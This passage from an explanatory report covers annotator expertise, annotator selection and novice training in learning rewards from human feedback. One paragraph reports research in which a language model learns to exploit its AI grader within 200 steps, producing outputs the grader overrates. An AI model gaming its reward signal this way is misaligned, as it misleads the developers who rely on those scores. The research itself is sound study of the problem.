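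Another option is to model the misleading cue directly. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, Factor-BT, that treats known irrelevant cues, such as an option's position on the screen, as a separate influence on each vote. A developer could treat polish the same way after finding evidence that it doesn't predict correctness. If the judgment is a matter of taste, there may be no such evidence, and the novices' preference for polish may not need correcting.

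### Expertise that varies by topic

A physician may be an expert on drug doses and a novice on contract law, so a single beta per person is often too simple. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let beta depend on the pair being judged. They simulated four annotators, each reliable about a different range of a robot's movements, and compared asking one at random with asking the one with the highest beta for that pair.

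Asking the best person raised the average reward from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. The walking result is more convincing because the pole-balancing results varied widely across five runs. The researchers gave the algorithm each annotator's true areas of expertise, so these figures show what a developer could gain from knowing those areas, without accounting for the effort of identifying them.

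A system can learn this kind of expertise if the topics have labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability separately on three sets of questions. This raised accuracy by as much as 12 points when each simulated annotator was good at only one set. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews other methods that also try to discover the topics.

Estimating each person's accuracy separately for more topics leaves less evidence for each estimate. The workers who judged ages made about 61 comparisons each, which would be only six per topic if there were ten topics. Someone who guesses at random has an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six right. A developer with so little data could base the first estimates on people's stated specialities and change them only as evidence accumulates.

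Some questions require more than one speciality. If a user asks whether they can sue over a drug's side effect, neither a physician nor a lawyer can judge the whole answer. Daniels-Koch and Freedman try to avoid comparisons that require several kinds of expertise by pairing similar movements, but this made little difference on the walking task and seemed to worsen results on the pole-balancing task. For a written answer, it may be better to ask the physician about the side effect and the lawyer about the claim, much as facts about bullets were separated from policy in the Denver police dispute.

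### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can save experts' time by showing them only the cases that others disagree about. For *OSReward*, three graduate students judged each recording of an AI agent, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This works well if mistakes are mostly random. But three novices who overvalue polish would all agree on about 41% of the pairs in which the polished answer is wrong, and 95% of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Because experts would never see these cases, developers should also send them a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

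*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) develops a more formal approach to the related problem of evaluating a series of decisions. It combines many easily obtained estimates with a few true labels and determines which cases should get those labels.

When mistakes are random, the most reliable person isn't always the best one to ask. If a perfectly reliable expert always picks A, the developer learns that A is better, but not by how much. If a less reliable person picks A 95% of the time, the gap is probably large, and if they pick it 60% of the time, it is probably small. For someone with a known beta who picks A with probability P, a standard measure of how much one vote reveals about the size of the gap is

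information = beta² · P · (1 − P)

With a true gap of 1.5, a vote from someone with a beta of 1 provides 0.149 units of information. A vote from someone with a beta of 4 provides only 0.039, because that person picks A 99.8% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, a vote provides 0.0025, because the person is nearly guessing.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses which annotator to ask. For each question, it calculates how much each annotator's answer should reduce its error about the reward weights, then asks the one whose answer should reduce it most. In simulations with 21 annotators, this worked better than always asking the most reliable one. The system tended to ask reliable annotators first, to learn which option was better, and less reliable annotators later, to learn by how much.

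Their method doesn't consider what each answer costs. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts the price of an answer from the system's reward, so the system should ask only when it expects the answer to improve its later choices by more than the price. One test simulated a vaccine trial in which the "annotators" were ways to detect COVID-19: a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a PCR test costing $62. The paper's method was the only one tested that both earned a high reward during the trial and identified the best vaccine.

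A rough version of the same calculation divides information by price. Suppose an expert with a beta of 1 charges $50 per comparison and a novice charges $1. For a gap of 1.5, the expert provides about 0.003 units of information per dollar. A novice with a beta of 0.5 provides 0.054, so the developer should hire novices. But a novice with a beta of 0.1 provides only 0.0025, so the expert is slightly better value.

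These calculations assume that people have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they follow them. If the novices overvalue polish, their cheap votes will look like good value, and the system could keep buying them while learning the wrong reward.

### Getting more from each expert review

Experts can also write comments instead of just voting. Ye and Benton use written feedback to update an AI grader, which then scores far more outputs than the expert could. In the more successful version of their method, they first train the grader to reproduce the expert's reviews, then train a language model to get high scores from the grader. Every few hundred steps, they collect expert reviews of the model's latest outputs and retrain the grader on those reviews. The new reviews matter because the language model keeps learning to produce outputs that the grader overrates.

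They tested this on writing short stories and planning research experiments, measuring how much of the improvement from training directly on expert scores the method could match with fewer expert reviews. On experiment plans, it matched all of the improvement with a tenth as many reviews. On stories, it matched about 80% with as little as a twentieth of the reviews, and all of it with a third. Putting the expert's guidance in the grader's instructions, without retraining the grader, required even fewer reviews but achieved at most about a third of the improvement.

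The comments contributed a lot. On stories, when the researchers trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, the language model learned to exploit the grader within 200 steps each time. When they selected reviews for the grader's instructions, choosing reviews of the outputs the grader was least sure about worked no better than choosing at random.

A stronger language model played the expert, so the savings might be smaller with people. The model's scores varied somewhat from one reading to the next, but a human expert might be less consistent and would get tired. Even the cheaper runs needed thousands of reviews, each with detailed comments. This approach makes the most sense when the alternative is asking an expert to review everything.

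### Training novices

Training novices better could reduce the expert time a project needs. Karelaia and Hogarth's findings suggest that information about the task helps more than marking individual votes right or wrong. A developer could, for example, give novices a chart showing that polished answers in the dataset were correct only half the time.

The novices don't have to become experts for their majority vote to usually be right. If training moved their weights halfway to the expert's, to 1.25 for correctness and 1 for polish, they would pick a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one 56% of the time, up from 27%. The majority of 101 independent votes would then be right about 90% of the time.

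Training can help even when novices can't check correctness at all, because it can replace a shared mistake with random errors, which average out. If novices learned that polish was uninformative and guessed instead, they would choose the correct answer half the time. With experts supplying one vote in five, the correct answer's share of the votes would rise from 38% to 56%.

However, better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Clearer instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts about correctness in *Multimodal RewardBench* from 61% to 75%. People probably understood the task better, but telling them to prefer the longer answer would also make them agree more. To find out whether training has worked, a developer has to test novices on new pairs with verified answers, including pairs where a misleading cue, such as length, favours the wrong answer.

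How much a short course can teach also depends on the skill. A minute's reading improved novices' judgments of chick photographs because someone had already found a simple visible cue. After an hour of training, crowd workers still agreed with communication experts less than those experts agreed with one another. An hour's course is unlikely to teach people to spot dangerous drug combinations, but it could teach them to look the combinations up.

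### When many novices can replace an expert

Novices can replace an expert when they notice the same cues, give them roughly the right weights, and make mostly independent mistakes. The number of novices needed depends on how consistent they are, which is measured by beta. For a reward gap of 1.5, one vote from an expert with a beta of 1 provides as much information as about three votes from novices with a beta of 0.5, or 60 votes from novices with a beta of 0.1.

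Even a small shared error can prevent voters from matching the precision of the larger number of independent votes. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier example, votes on a comparison can never give more precision than ten independent votes, however many are collected. Three novices could still replace the expert in this case, but no number of near-guessers could.

Even a large group of novices also can't replace an expert when they all miss the cue that matters or give it too little weight. To check for this, a developer can pick a few dozen cases where the likely surface cues point to the wrong answer, confirm the right answers with experts or verified sources, and see which answer most novices choose.
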